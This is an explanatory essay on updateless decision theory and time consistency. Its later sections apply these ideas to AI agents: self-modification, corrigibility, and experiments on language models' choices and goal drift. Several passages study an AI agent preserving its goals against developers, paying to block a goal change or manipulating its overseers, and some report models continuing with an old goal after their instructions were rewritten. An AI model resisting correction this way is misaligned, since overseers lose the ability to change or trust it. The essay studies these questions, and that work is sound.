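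She could instead adopt the uncertainty of the people who built her. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) suggests that an AI should inherit a "logical prior" from creators who couldn't do the calculation. The AI would use that prior to decide whether to pay Omega, but it would still compute the digit if someone offered it a straightforward bet. The notes raise the possibility that such a prior might be a probability distribution over inconsistent theories that the creators didn't yet know to be inconsistent. Whether the AI pays would then depend on how good its creators were at arithmetic, and a human has no such creators whose prior she could adopt.

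Using a digit instead of a coin also makes the agent harder for Omega to predict. If a coin lands heads, Omega can find out what the agent would have done after tails by showing tails to a copy of her. If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what she would do after proving that it is even, and no such proof exists. If Omega told a copy that the digit was even, a copy who checked the arithmetic would find that Omega was lying. Some readers of the 2012 post therefore thought the problem was ill-defined. Omega could tamper with the copy's calculation, but then its prediction might depend on which steps it changed.

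One reader of the post proposed that Omega assume the digit is even, then compare the shortest proof that the agent pays with the shortest proof that she refuses. If the first is much shorter, Omega counts her as someone who would pay. This works only if the digit is harder to determine than the agent's behaviour, because anyone who can quickly refute the assumption can use the contradiction to prove both that she pays and that she refuses.

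FDT's published equation doesn't determine what the agent should do here. It omits the condition that she has observed *x*, but she didn't learn the digit by observation, and her probabilities *P* already reflect whatever she has worked out. Dai, commenting on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026), says that his first versions of UDT also update on logic, and that a later version was an attempt to fix this "in a not very satisfying way".

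### What an agent loses by learning

An agent who expects Omega to use a digit of pi has a reason not to calculate that digit. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Martín Soto, who had studied the problem with Demski, argues that every piece of information, including this digit, involves the same trade-off. Learning it helps an agent in many situations, including ones she can't foresee. But if she lets it guide her choices, she stops cooperating with the versions of herself who would have learned something different, and in some situations that cooperation is worth more than the information.

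Soto argues that she can't avoid the problem by learning everything and then deciding what to use. If this decision depends on what she has learned, she has already lost the benefit, and if it doesn't, she isn't using the information. She could avoid the problem if she knew in advance what she would need the digit for or what Omega would offer, but usually she knows neither. If she needed the digit only for a television quiz, she could compute it during the show and then forget it. If she knew that Omega would make exactly this offer, she could commit to paying and then learn the digit for every other purpose.

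Yudkowsky objected in the comments that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant. Such an agent responds to new information as her past self would have wanted, so learning can't hurt her unless someone specifically punishes her for knowing things. The objection is right if she has a complete prior and can work out what it recommends for anything she might learn. Soto's difficulty concerns agents who don't meet these conditions. They have to calculate what their prior recommends, and the calculation may teach them something they would have wanted to ignore.

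An agent that ignores information can also lose more money over time. In another of Demski's cases, Omega returns every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 a week to an agent who would have kept paying after tails. Judged by the prior, paying every week forever is as good a deal as paying once, so a UDT agent never stops. After a hundred weeks she has handed over $10,000. Demski expects that many people who would happily pay the first time would feel foolish by then, and more so if Omega had used a digit of pi instead of a coin.

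He tentatively considers requiring that an agent eventually act on each thing she learns. Under this rule, she would pay Omega for a while and then stop. He also sketches a way to choose the prior by bargaining among the hypotheses it contains. A bargain might allow a few payments to Omega but not endless ones, and might give little to Lizard World, which demands so much from every other world. He hasn't worked out the details, and a single mugging is awkward for the idea because the hypothesis "tails" gets nothing in return for the $100.

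A simpler compromise is to set observations aside but act on the results of calculation. This agent would pay when Omega used a coin and refuse when it used a digit, and she would never have a reason to avoid thinking. She would lose out whenever someone made a good offer based on a digit. Soto thinks agents who try to predict one another are in situations with the same structure all the time, even if offers based on digits sound rare.

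### Racing to commit

His example is Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one driver plans to watch the other and swerve only if he doesn't, she lets him control what she does. Her plan seems sensible, but if he learns of it, he will drive straight on. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), quote an earlier post on such "commitment races", according to which the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins.

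In their version of the game, a driver loses 10 in a crash, loses 1 if she swerves and the other doesn't, and loses nothing if only the other swerves. Suppose two drivers can each commit to driving straight, and each is 95% sure the other will swerve. Committing has an expected value of 0.05 × (−10) = −0.5, which is better than losing 1 by swerving, so both commit and crash.

Each driver could have avoided this by thinking longer about the other, but Soto explains why a driver might be afraid to. Even a rough guess about what the other driver will do is information about him. If she concludes that he has probably committed himself, her best response is to swerve, and he may have predicted that. She may therefore commit before she has worked out what he will do. Soto quotes Demski, who describes two UDT agents in this position as being in "a race to make the most uninformed decision."

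Soto thinks most deliberation is probably safe and that agents who deliberate will discover this. The danger is that an agent might notice the race early, when her prior still contains wild opinions about everyone else. He compares extreme updatelessness to repeatedly betting everything on a favourable gamble, which gives the highest average winnings but ruins most people who do it. Agents who keep updating avoid crashes but lose to anyone who commits first. He doesn't claim to know whether they would last longer than extremely updateless agents.

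### Thinking of something new

Macé and colleagues are interested in agents who commit themselves and then realise that they overlooked a possibility. This differs from misjudging its probability, because the agent hadn't thought of it at all.

In one example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor who moves first and foresees her policy perfectly. He drives straight if she would swerve on seeing him do so, and swerves otherwise. Her best policy is to drive straight whatever he does, because then he swerves and she loses nothing. She adopts this policy, but he drives straight at her. It then occurs to her for the first time that some drivers are crazy and never swerve.

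If Alice is "closed-minded", she ignores the thought and keeps going. If she is "open-minded", she asks what prior she should have had at the start if she had thought of crazy drivers. She then follows the best policy by that prior among those consistent with what she has already done. If the revised prior gives probability *p* to the other driver being crazy, always driving straight is worth −10*p* and swerving when he drives straight is worth −1, so she should swerve if *p* is above 1/10. If she thinks she should have treated the two kinds of driver as equally likely, driving straight is worth −5, and she swerves.

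In the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, one reader suggested that Alice could have allowed from the beginning for "something I haven't thought of". One of the proposal's defenders agreed that this would reduce the risk of bad commitments. But once Alice has thought of crazy drivers in particular, she still has to choose between her old point of view and the better-informed one.

Other people can also exploit an agent's open-mindedness. A sane predictor who foresees Alice's response can drive straight at her to make her think of crazy drivers and swerve, so that she loses 1 instead of nothing. Macé and colleagues describe a second version of the rule, in which she keeps her old policy whenever revising it would expose her to this trick. She then keeps driving straight, which has an expected value of −5 under her revised prior. They prefer the first version because being hard to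 exploit is of little benefit to an agent who expects to crash half the time.

Open-minded agents still set aside a lot of what they know. Suppose Alice's revised prior gives crazy drivers a probability of only 1/20. Driving straight is then worth −0.5 and swerving −1, so she drives straight. But a sane predictor would have foreseen this and swerved, so she can tell that the driver coming towards her is crazy and that she will certainly crash. Although her prior now includes crazy drivers, she still follows the policy that is best under that prior instead of acting on what she sees, like the agent who takes the Left box in Bomb.

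The choice between 1/20 and 1/2 therefore matters a lot, and there is no agreed way to make it. Under one popular rule, "reverse Bayesianism", people who think of a new possibility keep the ratios between their old probabilities. Macé and colleagues note that the rule doesn't directly determine how much probability the new possibility should get, which is all Alice needs to know. Critics of the rule add that a new possibility can also be evidence about the old ones. Another of the proposal's originators, in the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, says they meant to allow for a second kind of revision, in which an agent changes her prior because she has thought harder about how to set priors.

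### Whether revision brings back inconsistency

In a footnote, Meacham lists candidates for an agent's initial credences. One, suggested by Dennis Whitcomb, is the credences of an ideal subject. This comes close to open-mindedness, because when Alice thinks of crazy drivers, she learns something about what an ideal subject would have believed and gets better at applying the same standard. But if ideal subjects know all of mathematics, she should refuse to pay when Omega uses a digit of pi, whereas she should pay if she uses a prior inherited from less capable makers.

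Meacham's variant for agents who are unsure of their initial credences allows more revision. It averages a policy's expected value over the candidate priors, weighting each by how likely the agent now thinks it is to have been hers. Suppose Omega asks her for $100 after an ordinary coin toss. Under one candidate prior, the coin was fair, so a policy of paying is worth $4,950. Under the other, heads was impossible, so the policy is worth −$100. She should pay as long as she gives the first candidate a probability above about 2%. If later evidence lowers that probability below 2%, she should stop paying.

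Revision, then, does bring back dynamic inconsistency in the strict sense. Alice planned to drive straight whatever happened and would gladly have bound herself to do so, but she swerved. Demski has an imaginary critic object that an agent who updates has a reason to turn herself into one who doesn't. Demski replies that no one has proved that a UDT agent would keep her own decision procedure, and that one who started with a broad and foolish prior probably wouldn't.

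Demski also thinks that agents should be unsure which prior is right. Suppose engineers know exactly what people value and want to build a UDT agent that uses the human prior. They have narrowed it down to two candidates and can't tell which is correct, but the machine will be able to. If the machine treated both as equally likely forever, it might do something catastrophic by the standards of the correct one, so the engineers would want it to find out which is correct and drop the other. Demski argues that people are in the same position with respect to themselves, because they are still working out what their prior should be. His critic's objection assumes that the agent already has a prior she fully endorses.

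Alice can still be consistent in a weaker sense. If she knows at the start that she hasn't thought of everything, she can plan to revise her prior when something new occurs to her, and then swerving is part of the plan. She may still have reasons to close her mind to such revisions. Macé and colleagues think this would require at least one of three things: revising takes more computation, it could lead her to beliefs or preferences that she now rejects, or other agents respond better to a closed mind. The sane predictor gives her a reason of the last kind, since he would have swerved for a closed-minded Alice.

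### Which worlds count

All these proposals assume that an agent has a reason to judge her choice by a prior that gives weight to worlds she knows she isn't in. In *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Schmied argues that she has no such reason unless she takes a view about what is real. In his example, someone blackmails an AI the moment it is switched on, before it could have committed itself to anything. The blackmailer is a near-perfect predictor who makes threats only when he expects payment.

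Schmied sees three ways to make sense of refusing. There may be other branches of reality in which the AI's refusal keeps it from being blackmailed. Refusing may somehow make the threat never have happened. Or the AI may be the abstract computation itself, whose output determines what happens in the physical world. He acknowledges that the AI could care about other branches without believing in them, but he doubts that anyone cares about things that don't seem real to them at some level. Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as free of such commitments, which Schmied thinks has confused both sides.

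Dai replied that in his first post on UDT he had openly taken seriously the idea that every mathematical structure exists. On that view, someone who sees tails has learned only which world she is in, and the worlds where the coin landed heads still exist and still matter to her. This fits ordinary coins well but not digits of pi, because, as Dai says, it seems to make no sense for impossible worlds to exist too. Schmied suggested that proving something is just another experience, so an agent who seems to have proved that the digit is even might be a version of herself who has made a mistake. That is believable for a long calculation, but to apply it to 2 + 2 = 4 she would have to doubt that she can add.

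Other readers denied that any special metaphysics is necessary. One said that a person with ordinary views about reality could judge actions by whether they belong to the strategy that wins most. Another pointed out that people use possible worlds in probability theory without believing in them. Schmied asked how refusing could count as winning for an AI that already faces the threat and will be worse off if it refuses. The first reader answered that the strategy of refusing has the best results, given the AI's model of the world.

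These replies show that an agent can follow an updateless rule without believing in other worlds. But "has the best results" means the best results on average, and calculating an average requires probabilities. Paying has the best results given what the AI believes after the threat arrives, but refusing does given what it would have believed before, so the pragmatic defence also needs a choice of prior. That choice remains even if every possible world exists, because the agent still has to decide how much each one matters to her, and those weights play the same role in the average as prior probabilities.

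## AI agents with long-run plans

Which prior to start from is a mostly theoretical question for people, because nobody can install one in them, but developers can give an AI agent both its prior and its goals. They can also copy the agent, run it in advance to see what it will do, edit it halfway through a job and leave it working for days. Situations that decision theorists had to invent become ordinary as a result. A test run before release is a prediction by simulation, and an edit can change an agent's goals in a second, whereas the goals of Parfit's nobleman changed over years.

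AI agents already interact with near-copies of themselves. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) point out that agents dealing with each other often run on the same family of language models, the text-trained programs behind chatbots. Game theory usually assumes that players decide independently, but this may be false for such agents.

### A plan that falls apart at the second step

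A software agent that learns from rewards needs a way to weigh a reward now against one later. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) let the weights change as the agent gets older and ask under what conditions it will keep to its plans.

In one example, the agent can take a reward of 4 at the first step and get nothing more, or take 1 and then choose at the second step between 3 immediately and 1 followed by 3 at the third step. At the start, it weights rewards at the three steps by 2, 1 and 2. By the second step, it weights rewards at that step by 3 and at the third step by 1.

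| Plan | Rewards | Value at step 1 | Value at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the 4 | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | – |
| Go on, then take the 3 early | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Go on, then wait | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The agent initially plans to continue and wait, because that plan is worth 9. At the second step, it prefers to take the 3 early, and does so. This outcome is worth only 5 by the agent's original weights, when it could have had 8. An agent that foresees the change in its preferences takes the 4 instead, just as the sophisticated Ulysses stops his ears.

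An agent that looks only a fixed distance ahead can do even worse. Suppose it can cash in once, for 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on, and it counts only the current reward and the next one. It prefers 2/3 at the next step to 1/2 now, so it waits. At the second step it prefers 3/4 to 2/3, so it waits again, and it goes on waiting forever. By contrast, an agent that multiplies rewards by 0.9 for each step of delay values its first four chances at 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.583, so it plans to cash in at the third step and does. Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs often search a fixed number of moves ahead. Serious trouble seems rare in practice, presumably because few games reward delay in this way.

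They prove that an agent keeps its plans in every environment if and only if its weights for the remaining steps stay in the same proportions. In symbols,

*d*(*k*, *t*) = *α*(*k*) × *d*(1, *t*),

where *d*(*k*, *t*) is the weight the agent gives at step *k* to a reward at step *t*, and *α*(*k*) rescales all the weights together. In the table, the weights for the second and third steps started at 1 to 2 and became 3 to 1. If weights depend only on how far off a reward is, then only constant-rate discounting meets the condition, as Strotz had found. An agent that counts all rewards equally up to a fixed date and ignores everything later also meets it, because the date doesn't move. Small departures do little damage. By the agent's first weights, its loss is at most roughly the sum of the step-to-step changes in its weights, so rounding errors are harmless.

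Lattimore and Hutter also consider an agent that knows its weights will change and treats its later selves as other players in a game. They prove that there is always a plan that no single self wants to depart from, but there may be several. The agent that looks one step ahead has two such plans, one to cash in at odd-numbered steps and the other at even-numbered steps. It gets 1/2 immediately under the first plan and 2/3 a step later under the second. They think this ambiguity is another reason to build agents with consistent weights.

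An agent with hyperbolic discounting can be time-consistent if it measures every delay from the start of the task instead of from the present. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) compares two learning agents with hyperbolic discounting on 50 Atari video games. Both agents had access to the elapsed time, but only one was time-consistent. The time-consistent agent did better in 33 of the games, with a median improvement of 8% across all 50. The comparison used only three training runs per game, so some of the results for individual games may be noise.

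### Whether an inconsistent agent would bind itself

If the agent in the table could fix its second choice at the first step, it would get 9 by its first weights, 1 more than it gets by taking the 4. It should therefore be willing to give up as much as 1 to bind itself. More generally, an agent that expects to abandon a good plan has a reason to bind or rewrite itself whenever it would lose less by doing so than by abandoning the plan. If the argument is right, inconsistency shouldn't last long in capable software, provided the agent foresees the change, can prevent it and would lose little by preventing it.

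Foresight is the weakest of these premises. An agent that wrongly expects to follow through on its plan already values that plan at 9, so it won't give up anything to bind itself, even though binding would raise its result from 5 to 9. That gain is four times what the foresighted agent gets.

A program that can edit its own code seems better able to bind itself than Ulysses, who needed a rope and a crew, although its later self can edit code too. If the agent only leaves itself a note telling it to wait, it will read the note at the second step and take the 3 anyway. If it rewrites its later weights, the later agent will want to wait and have no reason to undo the edit. An outside device, such as a second program that controls the money, works only if the later self can't get around it.

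One drawback of binding is that the agent loses flexibility. Suppose there is a probability *f* that the reward at the third step will disappear, and that the agent will know this by the second step. If it has bound itself to wait and the reward disappears, it gets only 1 and 1, worth 3 by its first weights. On average, binding is worth 9 − 6*f*, which is more than 8 only if *f* is below 1/6. A commitment to wait unless the reward has gone is worth 9 − 4*f* on average, so it is worth making if *f* is below 1/4. This better commitment takes more foresight, because an agent can't write exceptions for possibilities it hasn't thought of.

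An agent that meets all three conditions still needn't become a follower of FDT, since a CDT agent would turn itself into Son-of-CDT instead.

### Rewriting one's own goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, imagine an intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. Because of a bug, it can type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. If the agent judges the future by the utility function it will have then, it should type the command. If it judges the future by the function it has now, it can see that it would stop trying to win after the change, so it keeps playing chess.

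*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) models each action as having two parts, one that affects the world and one that selects the policy or utility function the agent will use next. It concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates what a modification will do and evaluates the future with its current utility function. Every optimal policy for such an agent leaves its behaviour essentially unmodified. Hibbard had already argued, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), that an agent looking ahead in this way won't choose to change its utility function or its discounting.

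Everitt and colleagues exclude the cases behind the argument that inconsistent agents will rewrite themselves, so their results don't contradict it. Their agents discount at a constant rate, so earlier and later selves agree on whether a reward is worth waiting for. They also assume that an agent's self-modifications can affect what it observes only through its actions, which rules out a predictor who reads the agent's code and fills a box accordingly. An agent can therefore have good reason both to protect its goals and to change how it decides.

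### Trusting a later self

A developer who makes a program safe wants it to stay safe after it has had the chance to edit itself. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them. They divide an agent into moments, each of which makes one decision. An earlier moment trusts a later one if, given the chance to modify the later one, it would not prefer to do so. Previous work on agents that act only on what they can prove ran into Löb's theorem, a result in logic that limits how far a system can prove that its own proofs are reliable. Demski and colleagues avoid that obstacle by studying agents that reason with probabilities.

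Their first theorem is about UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once. The theorem assumes "policy fairness", meaning that the agent's expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour. Under this assumption, a robot that rewires itself with a soldering iron does no better than one that pretends to and behaves the same way afterwards. For every policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to self-modify. Demski wrote in 2024 that no one had yet proved anything of this kind.

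The proof is short because its assumptions are strong. Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because an agent that makes all its choices in one calculation has no later decision-maker to trust. No realistic agent could do that calculation. Demski and colleagues want theorems about agents that can't predict exactly what their later selves will do.

UDT 1.0 is more realistic in this respect because it chooses one response at a time. But in problems like the coin game that exposed its flaw, a wrong guess about its other responses can trap it in a worse outcome, and it would do better by modifying itself into UDT 1.1. According to the second theorem, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to self-modify if policy fairness holds and it faces no such traps. Demski and colleagues object that the agent in their theorem trusts itself only because the theorem assumes it thinks its decisions are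 good.

In the third theorem, the agent knows that its later self will follow UDT 1.0 but doesn't know what that self will choose. The theorem requires five assumptions. Each modification changes only one response and can't set off another modification. Making a choice through a modification is worth exactly as much as making the same choice without one. The agent knows its own decision rule, and it expects its separate choices to fit together. It also expects the choice it will make to be at least as valuable as if it already knew which one it was. Demski and colleagues compare this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They call the theorems mathematical sketches that are far from practical advice.

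In these theorems, the agent also uses its own prior to judge whether to change, so an agent with a terrible prior can pass the test. This is a serious limitation for software with limited time to think, whose early beliefs may be almost arbitrary. Demski and colleagues would like such an agent to act on what it learns unless it has a good reason not to. They illustrate this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega tosses a biased coin. Omega asks the agent for $10 if the coin lands heads, and gives it $100 if the coin lands tails and Omega predicts that it would have paid on heads. The agent first sees some practice tosses. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses, UDT 1.1 uses them to estimate the bias and pays if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over every set of tosses the agent might have seen, UDT 1.1 ignores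 them and pays. No one has yet worked out how to get the same behaviour when the agent learns by calculation.

### When developers change the goal

Suppose developers plan to replace an agent's goal A with goal B partway through its work. Suppose also, for illustration, that a run without the change is worth 100 by the standard of A, and a run with it is worth 20.

Before the change, the agent's starting goals and its current goals are both A, so whether it is loyal to the former or always follows the latter, it should be willing to give up as much as 80 to prevent the change. Steve Omohundro argued that intelligent systems will tend to preserve their goals for this reason, and Everitt and colleagues formalised the argument. Evaluating the future by its current goals stops an agent from hacking those goals, but it also gives the agent a reason to stop its developers from changing them.

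After the developers change its goal from A to B, an agent that follows its current goals works for B and would resist a change back to A. An agent that follows its starting goals keeps working for A, unless the developers have also altered its record of those goals. Following current goals therefore makes a change effective once it has happened, but doesn't make the agent accept it in advance.

In 2015, Soares and three colleagues studied an AI's willingness to accept such changes to its goal, which they called "corrigibility". Demski and colleagues describe a corrigible system as one that doesn't want to interfere when people set out to modify it, whether by preventing the change, encouraging it or manipulating them. It is hard to make an agent corrigible by rewarding it for being changed. If the reward is below 80, the agent still wants to prevent the change, and if it is above 80, the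 agent has a reason to provoke one. At exactly 80 the agent is indifferent, so it has no reason to keep the mechanism for changing its goal in working order.

Demski and colleagues describe corrigibility as the AI trusting the humans. An agent might do so if it is unsure what it is supposed to want and thinks its developers know. Suppose it is 60% confident that they meant it to pursue A and 40% confident that they meant B, and that pursuing the intended goal is worth 1 and the other goal 0. Carrying on with A then has an expected value of 0.6, while letting the developers correct it is worth 1, because the agent learns from the correction which goal they meant. It loses this reason to accept correction once it is sure what they meant, or if they have since changed their minds.

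An FDT agent takes into account that developers can predict how it will respond. Suppose they release it only if testing leads them to expect that it will accept the change, and their predictions are right with probability *q*. If never being released is worth 0, a policy of accepting is worth 20*q* and a policy of resisting is worth 100 × (1 − *q*). An FDT agent should therefore accept if *q* is above 5/6, even after its release, when it could escape the change. A CDT agent would resist after release. But if developers release every agent and edit only the ones they expect to give in, an FDT agent has a reason to resist, just as it has a reason to refuse a blackmailer. Whether FDT makes software easier or harder to correct depends on how developers treat the agents they expect to resist.

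Developers could also plan for the change from the start by building an agent whose lasting goal is to follow their latest instructions. Its policy assigns an action to each instruction, so it can follow a new one without changing its policy. But an agent that wants to succeed at following instructions may prefer easy ones and try to influence which ones it gets, so the developers would still have to prevent it from manipulating them.

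### Better values or messier rules

Developers could follow Schwarz's suggestion and shape what a CDT agent cares about, for example by making it value keeping its word. But that concern would have to be strong enough that the agent keeps its promises when the stakes are higher, without being so strong that it keeps promises that no longer help anyone.

Current methods of adjusting a model's preferences are imprecise. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, located the parts of a small model, Qwen3-4B, involved in choosing between short-term and long-term options. They multiplied the odds that it favoured the long-term completion by about 3.4 by adding a pattern to its internal activity, but adding the pattern more strongly degraded its writing. Training can also produce preferences that nobody planned.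 Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found that models consistently prefer some kinds of work to others, such as technical jobs to real estate, in ways that training objectives don't easily explain.

MacAskill expects the best procedure to code into an AI to be messier than FDT or any of its rivals. Developers could test a messy set of rules against the situations their product encounters. But the rules may conflict or fail to apply in situations the developers didn't foresee. An agent able to revise its own rules might also replace the ones that seem arbitrary, and no tiling theorem covers such a mix of rules. For a program that can't edit itself and works under close supervision, MacAskill's approach seems more practical. The case for a single principle gets stronger as a program runs longer without supervision and has more control over its own code.

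### What language models say they would choose

Nobody wrote a decision theory into today's language models, so researchers have to test what training has produced. One of the main tests is DTBench, a set of Newcomb-like questions that Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues first released in 2024. According to the research group Epoch AI, the current set has 537 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 have correct answers and test whether a model understands such problems. Guessing gets 40% of them right. The other 130 are about attitudes, such as whether the model recommends taking one box. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the 407 correctly.

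More capable models also tend to give answers more favourable to EDT. Oesterheld and colleagues found this first, and Kundu and colleagues quote a similar finding from Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. But EDT agents take both transparent boxes and pay blackmailers, so a preference for EDT over CDT doesn't make an agent consistent over time. The questions also do little to distinguish EDT from updateless theories. After leaving out questions that might measure something else, Cooper examined the 17 attitude questions on which Opus 4.7 departed from EDT. Ordinary EDT and its updateless version recommend different answers on only two of them.

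Cooper describes one of the questions she left out. In it, an AI assistant notices that a program it is checking will train an agent to behave more as CDT recommends. Must the assistant warn the programmer? Opus 4.7 said no all four times. That counts as the "CDT" answer, but it may reflect the model's view of an assistant's duties more than its view of decision theory.

Kundu and colleagues asked nine models to choose in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They told the models how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and took ten samples at each level. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the old GPT-4o defected almost every time. As the similarity score rose, six models went from never cooperating to always cooperating, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time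 at a score of 80%, then went back to never cooperating as the score rose further.

Some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and usually assumed that the other player would defect if not. With the inmate's payoffs from the earlier example, that reasoning favours cooperating when the score is above 50%. The reasoning resembles how EDT and FDT agents reason about their twins. But some models also cooperated when told only that a score existed and was unavailable, and the Gemini and Claude models responded to scores that were random noise. Their cooperation may therefore depend as much on the wording as on any view about correlated choices.

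In the best-known experiment on preferences over time, from *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and amounts from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the amount a model valued as much as $1,000 now. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. The hyperbolic fit improved with model size. They excluded models whose answers didn't form a consistent curve.

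GPT-4o is now an old model, and the experiment could not show a preference reversal because every choice had an immediate option. To observe a reversal, the experimenters would have had to offer the same two payments twice, once far in advance and once when the earlier payment was due. The results fit both an agent that will abandon its plans and one that measures every delay from a fixed date and will keep them.

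More recent results cast doubt on a single discount curve. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that models' discount rates were three to eight times lower than people's on a standard 27-question test. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made one small model more impatient and a slightly larger one more patient. They also gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. The money had to be useful within one to five years, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B chose the larger sum about half the time, depending mainly on the order of the options. The Claude models, GPT-5.4 and a few other leading models chose correctly at least 95% of the time, though the smaller Claude models relied on a crude rule that failed at longer horizons.

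Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to rate futures in which their own preferences had reversed. Larger models rated these futures lower, especially when a strong preference was reversed. This fits the prediction that agents will want to preserve their goals, but the researchers say it isn't evidence that the models would resist a change.

### What language models do

*Mind the Gap* (2026) reviews earlier work showing that models, like people, don't always act on the preferences they state. Wang and colleagues therefore had 20 models choose one task from each pair and then do it. When the two tasks were a shorter and a longer version of the same job, models picked the shorter one more often for tedious work, such as alphabetical sorting, than for creative work. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome.

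More capable models had fewer cyclical preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Such cycles matter to anyone who gives a model money to manage, because a trader could lead it through the cycle and charge for every swap. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes the same danger and finds that models' preferences also change with how the options are presented. But a model can have perfectly consistent preferences at each moment and still abandon its plans. Neither the absence of cycles nor Wang and colleagues' separate short tasks can show whether a model will keep to a plan.

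Experiments on "goal drift" come closer, because they follow one agent through a long task. The *Technical Report* by Arike and colleagues (2025) introduced the method. They had models manage a simulated investment fund over more than 100,000 tokens, or word fragments. All the models they tested drifted to some extent from the goal in their instructions.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with models from late 2025. Each had to maximise profit for 30 steps while messages urged it to cut emissions instead. These models showed almost no drift. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued away from the original goal, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to it. An agent that reads a record of lapses as its own may take them as a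 precedent, as Ainslie's gym-goer does when she skips a day, but these lapses were another model's and the instructions had not changed.

Two other tests are relevant to changes made by developers. In one, the agent had instructions from the start to minimise emissions until it passed a threshold and then to maximise profit, so the change was part of a single plan. The newer models consistently identified when to switch, but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often failed to complete the switch.

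In the other test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then rewrote its original instructions to give it the environmental goal, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, but the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched. Menon and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models that kept pursuing profit had deliberately ignored the new goal, as agents loyal to an earlier plan would, or hadn't noticed it. Because Sonnet usually switched when it reasoned first, an oversight is more likely, at least in that model. To test for loyalty, experimenters would have to make sure that a model knew about the change and had a way to prevent it beforehand.
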